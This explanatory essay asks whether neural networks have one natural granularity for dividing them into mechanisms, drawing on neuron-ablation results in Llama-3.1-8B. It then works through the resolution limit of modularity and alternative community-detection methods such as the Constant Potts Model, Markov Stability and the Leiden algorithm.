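# Is there one right granularity for dividing a neural network into mechanisms?

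## What a privileged granularity would be

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program performs its task well. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Their developers design the training, but not the steps by which the trained model arrives at an answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps afterwards. They divide a network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions by interfering with the parts.

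A division of a network into mechanisms can have a few large parts or many small ones. The size of the parts is the division's granularity, and every method of division has a setting that changes it. A granularity is privileged if it follows from the network's structure and not from the analyst's method or settings. If a network has exactly one privileged granularity, a method that returns parts of another size divides it incorrectly. If it has none, two researchers can divide the same network differently without either being wrong.

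### The parts of a network

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which does this computation in layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum that feeds the later layers. The MLP contains neurons, each of which applies fixed weights to its inputs to compute a single number, its activation, which varies with the text. Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model used in the main example below, has about eight billion weights and 32 layers, with 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer.

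Researchers can read every one of these numbers exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that knowing all these low-level details is still not enough to understand the network. They borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. For a neural network, researchers know the full implementation but not the algorithm.

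Explaining a network by its mechanisms supplies that missing level piece by piece. A mechanism here is a part of a network that does an identifiable piece of its computation and can be studied in relative isolation. Someone who knows the mechanism knows where to intervene. The concept of a mechanism comes from the philosophy of science, where it means a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

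*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews why dividing a network into its architectural components, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, has had disappointing results. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Attention heads, the separate units of an attention block, have the same problem, and whole layers seem too coarse.

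Superposition is a common explanation of polysemanticity. A network can represent more concepts than a layer has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (a weighted combination of neurons) and only a few concepts are active at once. This makes the search much harder, because a layer of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons but infinitely many directions. Tools that look for directions, such as sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary), have their own learned parameters, so their results depend on the tool as well as the network.

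*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that neurons are the wrong unit. It found that about 200 MLP neurons account almost perfectly for how Llama-3.1-8B matches a verb to its subject, and that sparse autoencoders need about as many units. The paper suggests that neurons form a "privileged basis" because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with neurons. A privileged basis concerns which axes to describe activations along, but it leaves open how many neurons make up one part, so it is not a privileged granularity.

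### One behaviour at three granularities

In English, the word after "an" must begin with a vowel sound, and Llama-3.1-8B predicts one that does. Given "Diagnostic services play an", it assigns a probability of 0.75 to "essential". To find the parts responsible, researchers use ablation, which means they remove a part and see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the part's activations to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over many texts, which is less likely to put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

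The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the original distribution over next tokens and *q* the distribution after the ablation, then

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 before the ablation and 0.5 each after it. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the probability of the more likely outcome had dropped only to 0.78, the divergence would be about 0.05. If it had dropped to 0.003, the divergence would be about 4.9. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping *p* and *q* in the first case gives 0.51.

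A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating it greatly changes the output. It is *sufficient* if ablating everything else in some stated region of the network changes the output little. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, require a divergence of at least 0.7 for necessity and at most 0.2 for sufficiency. They found a group of six neurons, spread over six layers, that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". Their measurements let us compare three granularities.

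To test whole layers, they ablated all the MLP neurons in those six layers except four "always on" neurons, which matter for a large share of all texts. The median divergence was 3.15 over a sample of 8,000 texts ending in "an". The layers clearly matter, but they contain 86,016 neurons that also contribute to many other behaviours, and the result doesn't show which of them are involved here.

Ablating only the group of six neurons gave a median of 4.99, more than ablating nearly everything in their layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons keep promoting other words. Keeping the six and the four "always on" neurons while ablating the rest of those layers' MLPs gave 0.053. Ablating six random neurons made almost no difference. So the group is both necessary and sufficient, at least when the attention blocks and the other 26 layers run normally, as they did throughout these tests.

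The results for single neurons are more confusing. Shilov and colleagues took 100 texts on which the group had passed both tests, and left only the group's six neurons and the "always on" neurons active in the six MLPs. The mean divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. But keeping only one of the six, a neuron in layer 14, gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when none was kept. They call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly substitute for each other.

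The group therefore gives the best description of the three, though its boundary is not sharp. The neuron in layer 14 and another in layer 5 together reach a divergence of 0.07, almost as good as all six. Removing both raises the divergence only to 0.65, because the other four compensate for most of the loss. More than two neurons have to be removed before the behaviour fails badly, so a researcher who cares about sufficiency may draw a smaller part than one who cares about necessity. The finding about single neurons also doesn't hold for every behaviour. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

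### Explaining a subset or grouping the whole

Even a perfect account of those six neurons would cover only a tiny fraction of the model. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes two ways to simplify a network: explaining a subset of it in full, or grouping everything in it into coarser units and describing roughly how they interact. The first is like reading one chapter of a book, and the second is like reading a summary that covers the whole book without giving its exact wording.

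Let the network's behaviour be a function *f* from inputs to outputs. A subset explanation tends to predict *f* closely on a restricted set of inputs, such as texts that end in "an". A grouping explanation tends to predict some property of *f* on many inputs, such as whether the next word will be a noun, without predicting the word. The essay offers this as an intuition with exceptions, and a commenter objected that coarse models also hold only within some domain. The two approaches converge when the subset covers the whole network and the groups become very fine. This happened with a small network that performs modular addition, which researchers have reverse-engineered almost completely.

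The two kinds of explanation support different claims about granularity. The claim that a whole network has a natural granularity concerns groupings. Finding a well-defined mechanism of six neurons shows that one part of that size exists, but not that the rest of the network divides into parts of about six neurons, or divides cleanly at all.

### Three possible answers

Much of the field has worked on the assumption that there is *one natural granularity*. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints", and Williams and colleagues quote other authors who hope for the "ground truth" features of a network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, turned the hope into a definition. A set of units is canonical if it is

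- unique, so that no rival set would do as well;
- complete, so that it leaves out nothing the network uses;
- atomic, so that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. A unit for "blue square" is not atomic if a unit for "blue" and a unit for "square" can do its work.

Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes and concluded that the autoencoders do not find canonical units. The researchers are unsure whether such units exist, and advise choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

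Another possibility is that there are *several nested granularities with gaps between them*. Williams and colleagues take this picture from the life sciences, where mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. For example, the firing of a neuron in the brain is a simple event at one level and the result of ion channels opening and closing at the next level down, and both levels are equally real.

A hierarchy of this sort would fail the canonical standard. The body divides into both organs and cells, so neither list is unique, and organs are not atomic. These levels are still more than a convention, because there are sizes between them at which the body has no level of organisation. Blocks of a million cells each, for example, would mostly do nothing identifiable. Failure to find canonical units therefore counts against a single atomic level but is little evidence about whether a network has levels.

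The remaining possibility is *a continuum*, in which descriptions get steadily finer or coarser with no natural stopping place, and the analyst chooses where to divide the network. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, leans this way, remarking that one only ever interprets a network at a given precision. Some decompositions would still be better than others for a given purpose, such as detecting deception or controlling outputs. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

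That pluralism fits a nested hierarchy equally well, since an analyst with a given purpose could be choosing among three levels or among indefinitely many. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network that generalises must have picked up regularities from its training data, so it has internal structure that an explanation can describe correctly or incorrectly. Their argument does not determine the size of the pieces, however, so it is compatible with all three answers.

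### Four tests

Researchers use four kinds of evidence to try to show that a division belongs to the network and is not a product of their method: different methods find the same division, it recurs in repeated runs, ablating its parts has separable causal effects, and it persists over a range of settings.

Agreement between methods is informative to the extent that the methods differ. Two methods that both use neurons as the unit, or both reward sparsity, may agree for that reason alone. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that researchers often start from a favoured unit, get promising results with it, and then assume that the behaviour is organised at that level. They propose treating the unit as a hypothesis and checking it against neighbouring levels.

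Comparing the output of two methods or two runs also takes a measure of likeness. For directions in activation space researchers commonly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of about 0.71. The analyst decides how much similarity counts as a match. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for one model and 0.4 for another.

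To test for recurrence, a researcher retrains the tool from a different random starting point, or retrains the network itself, and looks for the same parts. Coarser parts may recur even when finer ones don't. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual features from sparse autoencoders changed from run to run, but the subspaces that groups of them occupied recurred.

A part is causally separable if ablating it disrupts its own behaviour and leaves others largely intact. Of the four tests, this is the closest to the definition of a mechanism, but its results are easy to misread because later components can partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by different amounts on different inputs. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The measured effect of an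 ablation therefore combines the loss of the part with the response of the rest of the network. Even a clean result shows only that the part matters, and further experiments are needed to find out what it does.

No single test is enough to show that a granularity is privileged. For example, any two researchers will count 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, but dividing the network into whole layers does very little to isolate its mechanisms.

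Persistence is the most direct way to choose between the three answers. The researcher changes the granularity setting in small steps and checks whether the parts stay the same. One long stable range would point to a single natural granularity, several stable ranges separated by unstable ones to a nested hierarchy, and steady drift to a continuum. The result may differ between regions of a network. A mechanism can be stable over a range in which its neighbours are splitting or merging, so a method that applies one setting to the whole network may miss it. Shilov and colleagues ran their search at six settings and pooled the results, reasoning that no single setting suits every mechanism.

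## Why modularity scores miss small communities

Researchers who look for mechanisms without choosing a behaviour in advance often start by turning the network into a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. In the graph that Shilov and colleagues built from Llama-3.1-8B, the nodes are MLP neurons. A link joins two neurons if they influence the same predictions far more often than expected by chance, given how often each is influential. The researchers then look for communities, groups of nodes linked more densely to each other than to the rest of the graph. Each community is a candidate mechanism that they can test by ablation.

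A graph has an enormous number of possible partitions (divisions that put every node in exactly one community), so researchers need a score to choose among them. A very common one is modularity, or Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. An algorithm searches for the partition with the highest Q. That partition depends on how many links the whole graph has, so the same nodes may form two communities in a small graph and one in a large graph. Its granularity is therefore not privileged, though it can look that way because nobody has to tell the algorithm how many communities to find.

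### The score and its null model

Modularity compares the links inside each community with the number expected by chance:

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²].

The sum runs over the communities. L is the number of links in the whole graph, and l is the number inside the community. The degree of a node is the number of links that end at it, and d is the total degree of the community's nodes. A link inside the community adds two to d, because both of its ends are in the community, and a link to a node outside adds one.

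The first term, l/L, is the share of all links that lie inside the community. It would be a poor score by itself, since putting every node in a single community would give the maximum of 1. The second term is the share that would lie inside by chance, according to a null model, which is a randomised version of the graph. Fortunato (2007), in *Quality functions in community detection*, explains this term by cutting every link in half and rejoining the 2L loose ends at random, so that each node keeps its degree but gets new neighbours. A random end belongs to the community with probability d/2L, so both ends of a link do with probability (d/2L)².

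Two triangles joined by one link form a graph with seven links, in which each triangle has l = 3 and d = 7. The obvious partition, with each triangle as its own community, has the highest score, Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. A single community of all six nodes scores 0, and six single-node communities score about −0.17.

Q cannot exceed 1, and researchers often take values above about 0.3 or 0.4 as a sign of real communities. Fortunato's review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns that random graphs can also reach high values, because their links cluster by chance. A high maximum Q is therefore evidence of communities only if it is clearly above the maxima for randomly rewired graphs with the same node degrees.

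### When merging two communities raises Q

Suppose that communities A and B have total degrees d_A and d_B, with l_AB links between them. Merging them brings those links inside, which raises the first term by l_AB/L. It also raises the expected share, from (d_A² + d_B²)/4L² to (d_A + d_B)²/4L². The overall change is

ΔQ = l_AB/L − d_A d_B/(2L²).

Merging therefore raises Q whenever l_AB exceeds d_A d_B/2L, the number of links the null model predicts between A and B. This seems reasonable, since two groups with more links than expected may well belong together. But if A and B stay the same while the rest of the graph grows, the expected number shrinks and eventually falls below one. A single link between A and B is then more than expected, so merging them raises Q.

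If two communities have the same total degree d and one link between them, merging them raises modularity Q when d < √(2L), where L is the number of links in the graph. For communities with few outside links, d is about 2l, where l is the number of internal links in each, so the condition is roughly l < √(L/2). This threshold is about 100 internal links in a graph with 20,000 links, and about 1,000 in a graph with two million. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) derived it in *Resolution limit in community detection* and named it the resolution limit.

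The condition does not depend on how many nodes A and B have or how the links inside them are arranged. It applies even if they are cliques, the densest possible communities, in which every node is linked to every other. √(L/2) is also the lowest value the threshold can take. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that communities with many links between them can merge even if each contains almost a quarter of the links in the graph.

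Modularity scores miss small communities because the null model assumes that any node could link to any other, however distant. Fortunato objects that a node in a large network usually interacts with only a limited number of others. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) also traces this limit to the null model, but treats it as a reason for caution rather than for abandoning modularity. As *Community detection in networks* (2016) stresses, a better search algorithm would not remove the limit, because the problem lies in the score that the algorithm maximises.

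### Thirty cliques in a ring

Fortunato and Barthélemy's standard example is a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes and therefore ten links, and a single link connects it to the next clique. The graph has 30 × 10 + 30 = 330 links, and the obvious partition has 30 communities. For each clique l = 10 and d = 22, so

Q(cliques) = 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] ≈ 0.876.

Now merge neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs. Each pair has l = 21 and d = 44, which gives

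Q(pairs) = 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] ≈ 0.888.

The null model predicts 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73, links between two neighbouring cliques. The graph has one, so merging them raises Q. An algorithm that maximises Q perfectly will therefore return a partition that wrongly merges neighbouring cliques.

For a ring of n cliques with p nodes each, the separate cliques score higher than the pairs only if p(p − 1) + 2 > n. With five-node cliques the left side is 22, so the separate cliques score higher in a ring of 21 or fewer, the two partitions tie at 22, and the pairs score higher in any larger ring with an even number of cliques. Groups of three five-node cliques score higher than the pairs once the ring has more than 66 cliques.

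| Cliques in the ring | Q, separate cliques | Q, pairs | Q, groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.826 | 0.788 | 0.720 |
| 24 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.845 |
| 30 | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.870 |
| 90 | 0.898 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

In a ring of 20 cliques, the partition with the highest modularity separates all the cliques. If ten more are inserted at one point in the ring, the best partition instead pairs the cliques, including those far from the insertion whose members and neighbours are unchanged. Fortunato describes a social equivalent, in which two circles of friends become connected because someone in one befriends someone in the other. Because the combined network is larger, maximizing modularity may now put two close-knit groups in one community, even if they are far from the new friendship.

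*From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) points out that if a researcher takes a merged pair of cliques out of the graph and analyses it alone, maximising modularity splits it again. For two of the five-node cliques, the split scores 0.45 and the merged pair scores 0.

The problem also affects measures other than the original formula. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) tested four measures, including a directed version of Q, on rings of four-node cliques. Once the ring had 16 cliques, all four scored pairs of cliques higher than single cliques. One of them, a version of modularity for overlapping communities, did so with only six cliques.

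Rings of cliques are artificial, and the limit matters less in some other graphs. The same paper generated random graphs of 1,000 nodes with known communities of a few dozen nodes each. On seven of nine graphs, directed modularity was higher for the known communities than for any of the merged or randomly split alternatives. In the other two, most links ran between communities, which makes the communities hard for any method to find.

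The results were worse for co-authorship graphs, where publication venues served as the reference communities. The reference partition scored at least as well as every alternative on eight of ten graphs with five venues, but on none with 60 or more. This is weaker evidence than the ring, because the margins were typically below 0.01 and venues may not match the graph's real communities. But it suggests that modularity is least reliable when a graph has many small communities, as a graph of neurons would if most mechanisms are small.

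### What the number of communities measures

Fortunato and Barthélemy also worked out which connected graph with L links has the highest possible modularity. If it consists of m equal communities in a ring, then

Q = 1 − m/L − 1/m.

Dividing the network into more communities puts more links between them, which lowers the score through the term m/L. With fewer communities, more links would fall inside them by chance, which lowers the score through the term 1/m. The score is highest at m = √L, when each community has about √L links. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) reports that methods that maximise modularity tend to find about √L communities in practice. For the ring with 330 links, √L is about 18, which is closer to the 15 pairs than to the 30 cliques.

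A larger example is a graph of products on Amazon, with links between items that customers often bought together. It has about 2.46 million links, and the square root of that number is about 1,570. Earlier researchers had divided the graph into 1,684 communities by approximately maximising Q. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that more than 95% of those communities were small enough that they might be combinations of smaller ones.

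The number of communities found by maximizing modularity therefore depends on the size of the graph as well as its structure. A ring of 20 five-node cliques and a ring of 40 both give 20 communities, because the method merges neighboring cliques in the larger ring into pairs. A researcher comparing the two results would wrongly conclude that the rings have the same number of parts. Comparing a small language model with a large one this way carries the same risk.

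*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used modularity to group the attention heads of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The graph had 133 nodes and 717 links, with the links based on how strongly the weights allow one head to read what another writes. The best partition found had five communities and a modularity score (Q) of 0.283. One community contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and ablating that community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its context. This is good evidence that the community includes a copying mechanism, but not that the heads form exactly five parts, because any of the five communities could be a combination of smaller ones.

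The number of links depends partly on the analyst's choices. Shilov and colleagues kept a link only if two neurons had appeared together at least five times and their association was at least eight standard deviations above chance. They then used a different score, with an adjustable resolution. If they had maximised modularity instead, a stricter cut-off would have left fewer links and lowered the resolution limit, which could have changed the communities even though the language model stayed the same.

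Link weights also affect which communities modularity can detect. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (Chen, Kuzmin and Szymanski, 2015) explains that the formula for Q also works for weighted graphs if one adds up the weights instead of counting links. If the links between cliques in the ring of 30 have a weight of 0.1 and all the others have a weight of 1, the threshold for detecting a clique falls to an internal weight of about 3.8. Each clique has an internal weight of 10, so dividing the ring into single cliques now scores higher than dividing it into pairs. Good weights can therefore solve the problem, but choosing them requires some idea of which links run between communities.

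Fortunato concluded that modularity is suitable for comparing partitions only when they have the same number of communities. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* reached the same conclusion about all four measures it tested, and added that the partitions should have similar distributions of community size. This rules out using these scores to choose a granularity, because partitions of different granularity have different numbers of communities.

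### Dividing each community again

One remedy is to run the method again inside each community, ignoring the links that leave it. This works for the ring, where the first run returns 15 pairs of cliques and the second splits each pair into its two cliques. A third run changes nothing, because every way of splitting a clique gives a negative Q.

Fortunato and Barthélemy ran modularity maximisation a second time on five real networks to split the communities found in the first run. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, a graph of 306 neurons, four communities became 15. In a network of gene regulation in yeast, nine became 57. Each of the smaller groups still had more internal links than expected under the null model for the whole network, so it met modularity's own criterion for a community. Yet the total Q fell, from 0.402 to 0.361 for the worm, so maximising Q for the whole network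 had missed these groups.

They called the procedure useful but "not safe", and the main difficulty is knowing when to stop. In *Absence of a resolution limit in in-block nestedness*, Mariani, Palazzi and colleagues (2020) repeated it on 82 real networks until the communities stopped changing. One run should have been enough if there were no resolution limit and the search algorithm always found the best partition, but most of the networks needed many. Some of the extra runs may have been due to the algorithm rather than the resolution limit.

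Dividing a graph until no split has a positive Q would divide some graphs too finely. A chain of four nodes has no communities in the ordinary sense, but cutting it in the middle gives a Q of 0.17. In *Identifying network communities with a high resolution*, Ruan and Zhang (2007) therefore divide a community further only if the split has a Q of at least 0.3 and that Q is at least two standard deviations above the average for randomly rewired versions of the same community. They chose 0.3 because most real networks reach it, and reported that the results changed little over a wide range of thresholds.

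These conventions are sensible, but the analyst chooses them. Fortunato writes in his review that there is no obvious rule for when to stop, and that comparisons with rewired graphs can mislead in both directions. Some graphs that most people would consider unstructured score far above their rewired versions, and some graphs with accepted communities do not.

The review also objects that each run uses a different null model. In the ring, the first run compares the communities with a random graph of 330 links and the second with one of 21. The second run may treat two identical groups differently if the first run puts them in communities of different sizes.

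A second run also cannot repair a community that the first run split. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) found that maximising modularity tends to split large communities as well as merge small ones, and dividing the results again addresses only the merging.

Merging two communities is not always a mistake. Ruan and Zhang distinguish between two cliques joined by one link, perhaps by accident, and two cliques joined by many more links than chance would produce. In the second case, the pair may be a real community with two smaller ones inside it. They compare this to how the head of the United Nations might see each country as a community, while a schoolchild sees each class as one. A network with nested mechanisms would have both levels, but the partition with the highest Q can show only one.

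## Methods that adjust or infer the resolution

Researchers who want coarser or finer communities than modularity returns use scores with an adjustable resolution parameter. Modularity with an extra multiplier, the Constant Potts Model and Markov Stability all have one, and the analyst has to choose its value. The nested stochastic block model instead estimates the number of groups from the graph, using assumptions about how the links arose. Each of these methods can find communities that ordinary modularity merges, but the granularity still depends on the analyst's choices.

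### Modularity with a multiplier

Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, started from the principle that a good partition groups linked nodes together and keeps unlinked nodes apart. Their score multiplies the null-model term of modularity by a number γ (gamma):

Q_γ = Σ [l/L − γ(d/2L)²].

As before, L is the number of links in the graph, l is the number inside a community, and d is the total degree of the community's nodes. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary modularity. A larger γ increases the penalty on communities with a high total degree, so the best partition has more, smaller communities. When γ is close to 0, the best partition puts every node in one community.

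Merging communities A and B now raises the score if the number of links between them exceeds γ d_A d_B/2L. In the ring of 30 five-node cliques, neighbouring cliques share one link, and the expected number under the null model is 0.73. Merging neighbours in pairs therefore raises the score until γ reaches 1/0.73, or about 1.36. Above that value the separate cliques score higher. Breaking nodes off a clique starts to raise the score only when γ reaches about 30.

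The multiplier γ shifts the resolution limit but doesn't remove it. Two communities with the same total degree d and one link between them merge when d < √(2L/γ), so raising γ from 1 to 4 halves the threshold. But the threshold still grows with the graph, and keeping the cliques separate in a ring of 300 requires a γ above 13.6. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues showed that the limit remains in the general case in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, and noted that no known principle gives the right γ in advance. *Community detection in networks* points out that the right value depends on community sizes, which researchers usually don't know.

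### The Constant Potts Model

The threshold grows with the graph because the null-model term contains L. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, dropped the null model and compared each community with a constant density instead. In their Constant Potts Model, a partition scores

Σ [l − γ n(n − 1)/2],

where n is the number of nodes in a community and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs they form. Merging A and B adds l_AB links and n_A n_B pairs, so it raises the score if

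l_AB/(n_A n_B) > γ.

The left side is the density of links between the two groups, which is the share of possible links that exist. Communities should therefore be denser than γ inside and sparser than γ between each other. Two neighbouring cliques in the ring have one link out of 5 × 5 = 25 possible links, so they stay apart for any γ above 0.04, however long the ring is. Each clique stays whole up to γ = 1 because every possible link inside it exists.

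Traag and colleagues call a score *resolution-limit-free* if any set of communities from its best partition of a graph is still a best partition when those communities are analysed alone, with only the links within and between them. Ordinary modularity fails this test on the ring of 30 cliques, because it merges two cliques in the full ring but separates the same two when they are analysed alone.

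A score whose merging threshold ignores the size of the graph can still group the same nodes differently when part of the graph is taken out. Suppose a score merges two groups when l_AB exceeds γ d_A d_B, with no division by 2L. Each clique in a ring has d = 22, so neighbours merge when γ is below 1/484, whatever the length of the ring. Taking two neighbouring cliques out of the ring removes their links to the other cliques, which lowers each d to 21 and raises the threshold to 1/441. For γ between 1/484 and 1/441, the score separates the two cliques in the ring but merges them once they are taken out.

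The Constant Potts Model passes because each pair of nodes' contribution to the score depends only on whether those two nodes are linked. Traag and colleagues proved that any score in the family they studied passes if it is local in this sense. They also found that very few sensible scores could pass without this property.

A resolution-limit-free score can still merge the cliques. The Constant Potts Model prefers pairs once γ falls below 1/25 and groups of three once it falls below 1/75, though these values are the same in every ring. The analyst therefore still has to choose γ, and an automatic choice can bring the old problem back. One tempting rule is to set γ to the link density of the whole graph, but that density falls as the ring grows:

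| Cliques in the ring | Modularity separates them if γ exceeds | Constant Potts Model separates them if γ exceeds | Link density of the whole ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.044 |
| 30 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 13.6 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

With this rule, the Constant Potts Model would separate the cliques in the ring of 20, pair them in the ring of 30, and group them in fives in the ring of 300.

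The choice of γ also matters more than the choice of score in some tests. Traag and colleagues generated graphs with known communities and set γ halfway between the average density inside the communities and the density between them. The Constant Potts Model recovered the communities very well with this γ, but did much worse with γ set to the density of the whole graph. Modularity improved similarly when they chose its γ from the known communities. Researchers studying a real network don't know its communities in advance, and the paper leaves open how to choose a meaningful resolution.

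### Markov Stability

Markov Stability measures how long a random walk stays inside a community. The walk starts at a node chosen with probability proportional to its degree, and each step follows a random link. *The stability of a graph partition* (Delvenne, Schaub and colleagues, 2013) compares the walk to a drop of ink in a vessel divided into connected chambers. The ink spreads through the chamber where it lands before much of it leaks into the others.

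The score of a partition at time t is

r(t) = Σ [P(t) − (d/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the communities and P(t) is the probability that the walk is in the community both at the start and at time t. It may leave and return in between. After a very long time, the position of the walk no longer depends on where it began, so P(t) approaches (d/2L)². The score therefore measures how much more often the walk is still in its original community than it would be by chance.

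To calculate P(t), let M be the table of one-step probabilities, in which Mᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from node i to node j. Then

P(t) = Σ (kᵢ/2L)(Mᵗ)ᵢⱼ,

where kᵢ is the degree of node i and the sum runs over all pairs of nodes i and j in the community. At t = 1 this is the chance of starting in the community and following an internal link, which equals l/L. The score at t = 1 is therefore ordinary modularity. For the two triangles joined by one link, P(1) is 3/7 for each triangle, and the total is again 0.36.

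At t = 0 the walk hasn't moved, and the best partition puts every node in its own community. As t increases, the walk has time to leave small groups but not larger ones, so the best partition usually becomes coarser. In a common version, the steps happen at random moments, on average one per unit of time, so t can take any value. A linear approximation to this version gives the same best partition as Q_γ with γ = 1/t. With that approximation, the cliques in the ring of 30 stay separate if t is below about 0.73.

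*Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks* (Lambiotte, Delvenne and Barahona, 2015) tests the method on 16 nodes arranged in nested groups, with weaker links at each higher level. As the time t increased, the best partition changed from 16 single nodes to eight pairs, then four groups of four, then two groups of eight. Each partition remained the best over an interval of t, which is one sign that a granularity reflects the graph's structure. The two-way split is weaker evidence than the others, because at very long times the best partition of almost any graph has two communities.

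An analyst who examines all times need not choose one value of t in advance, but must still choose the kind of walk. Lambiotte and colleagues compared two walks on the nervous system of *C. elegans*. The first waits equally long at every node on average, while the second leaves high-degree nodes sooner. At t = 7.8, each walk gave three large communities, but their membership differed. The first walk's communities had similar total degrees (5,753, 5,561 and 6,284). The second walk's had totals of 1,984, 11,782 and 3,424, and one of them contained 18 of the 20 best-connected neurons. A linear approximation to the second walk gives the Constant Potts Model, so choosing between the two walks resembles choosing between that model and modularity.

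### How Louvain and Leiden search for a partition

Checking every partition of a large graph is impossible, so researchers search for a high score with approximate algorithms. The Louvain algorithm works with any of these scores:

1. Put every node in its own community.
2. Visit the nodes one at a time and move each to the community that raises the score most, until no move raises it.
3. Turn each community into a single node, add up the links between communities, and return to step 2 with this smaller graph.

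The algorithm stops when the score no longer rises. Its weakness is that step 3 makes every merger permanent unless the researcher runs the algorithm again. Suppose one node is the only link between two halves of a community. If step 2 moves that node elsewhere, the halves are disconnected, but moving any remaining node to another community may still lower the score. Step 3 then merges the two halves into one node, and the algorithm can't separate them.

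Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Running Louvain repeatedly raised the score but made this problem worse. The problem is separate from the resolution limit and also occurs with the Constant Potts Model.

Their Leiden algorithm adds a refinement between steps 2 and 3. Inside each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those that are well connected to the rest of the community. It picks at random among the mergers that raise the score, favouring those that raise it more. This may split a weakly connected community into several pieces. Leiden turns each piece into a node of the smaller graph, so the pieces can later move to different communities.

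Traag and colleagues proved that every community Leiden finds is connected. When run repeatedly, Leiden eventually reaches a partition where moving a subset of any community elsewhere would not raise the score. In their tests, it also reached higher modularity than Louvain, for example 0.9341 against 0.9301 on a graph of Amazon products. Shilov and colleagues used Leiden to search for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

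### Communities of very unequal size

A single γ applies to the whole graph, which causes problems when some communities are much larger than others. Xiang and Hu (2011) demonstrated this in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* with a ring of six large cliques and twelve small ones, with two small cliques between each consecutive pair of large ones. Each small clique has six nodes, and a single link joins each clique to the next.

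When the large cliques had 16 nodes each, modularity with a multiplier γ found all 18 cliques for γ between about 1.8 and 7.5. When they had 48 nodes each, no value worked, because the large cliques broke up at about 6.2 and the small ones separated only at about 13.6. Just above 13.6, the best partition consisted of the 12 small cliques and 288 single nodes from the large cliques.

For communities with few outside links, this failure occurs when the total degree of a small community is less than the square root of a large community's total degree. The size of the graph has no effect, because both critical values of γ are proportional to L. In this example, the Constant Potts Model returns all 18 cliques for any γ between 1/36, the density of links between two small cliques, and 1, the density inside every clique.

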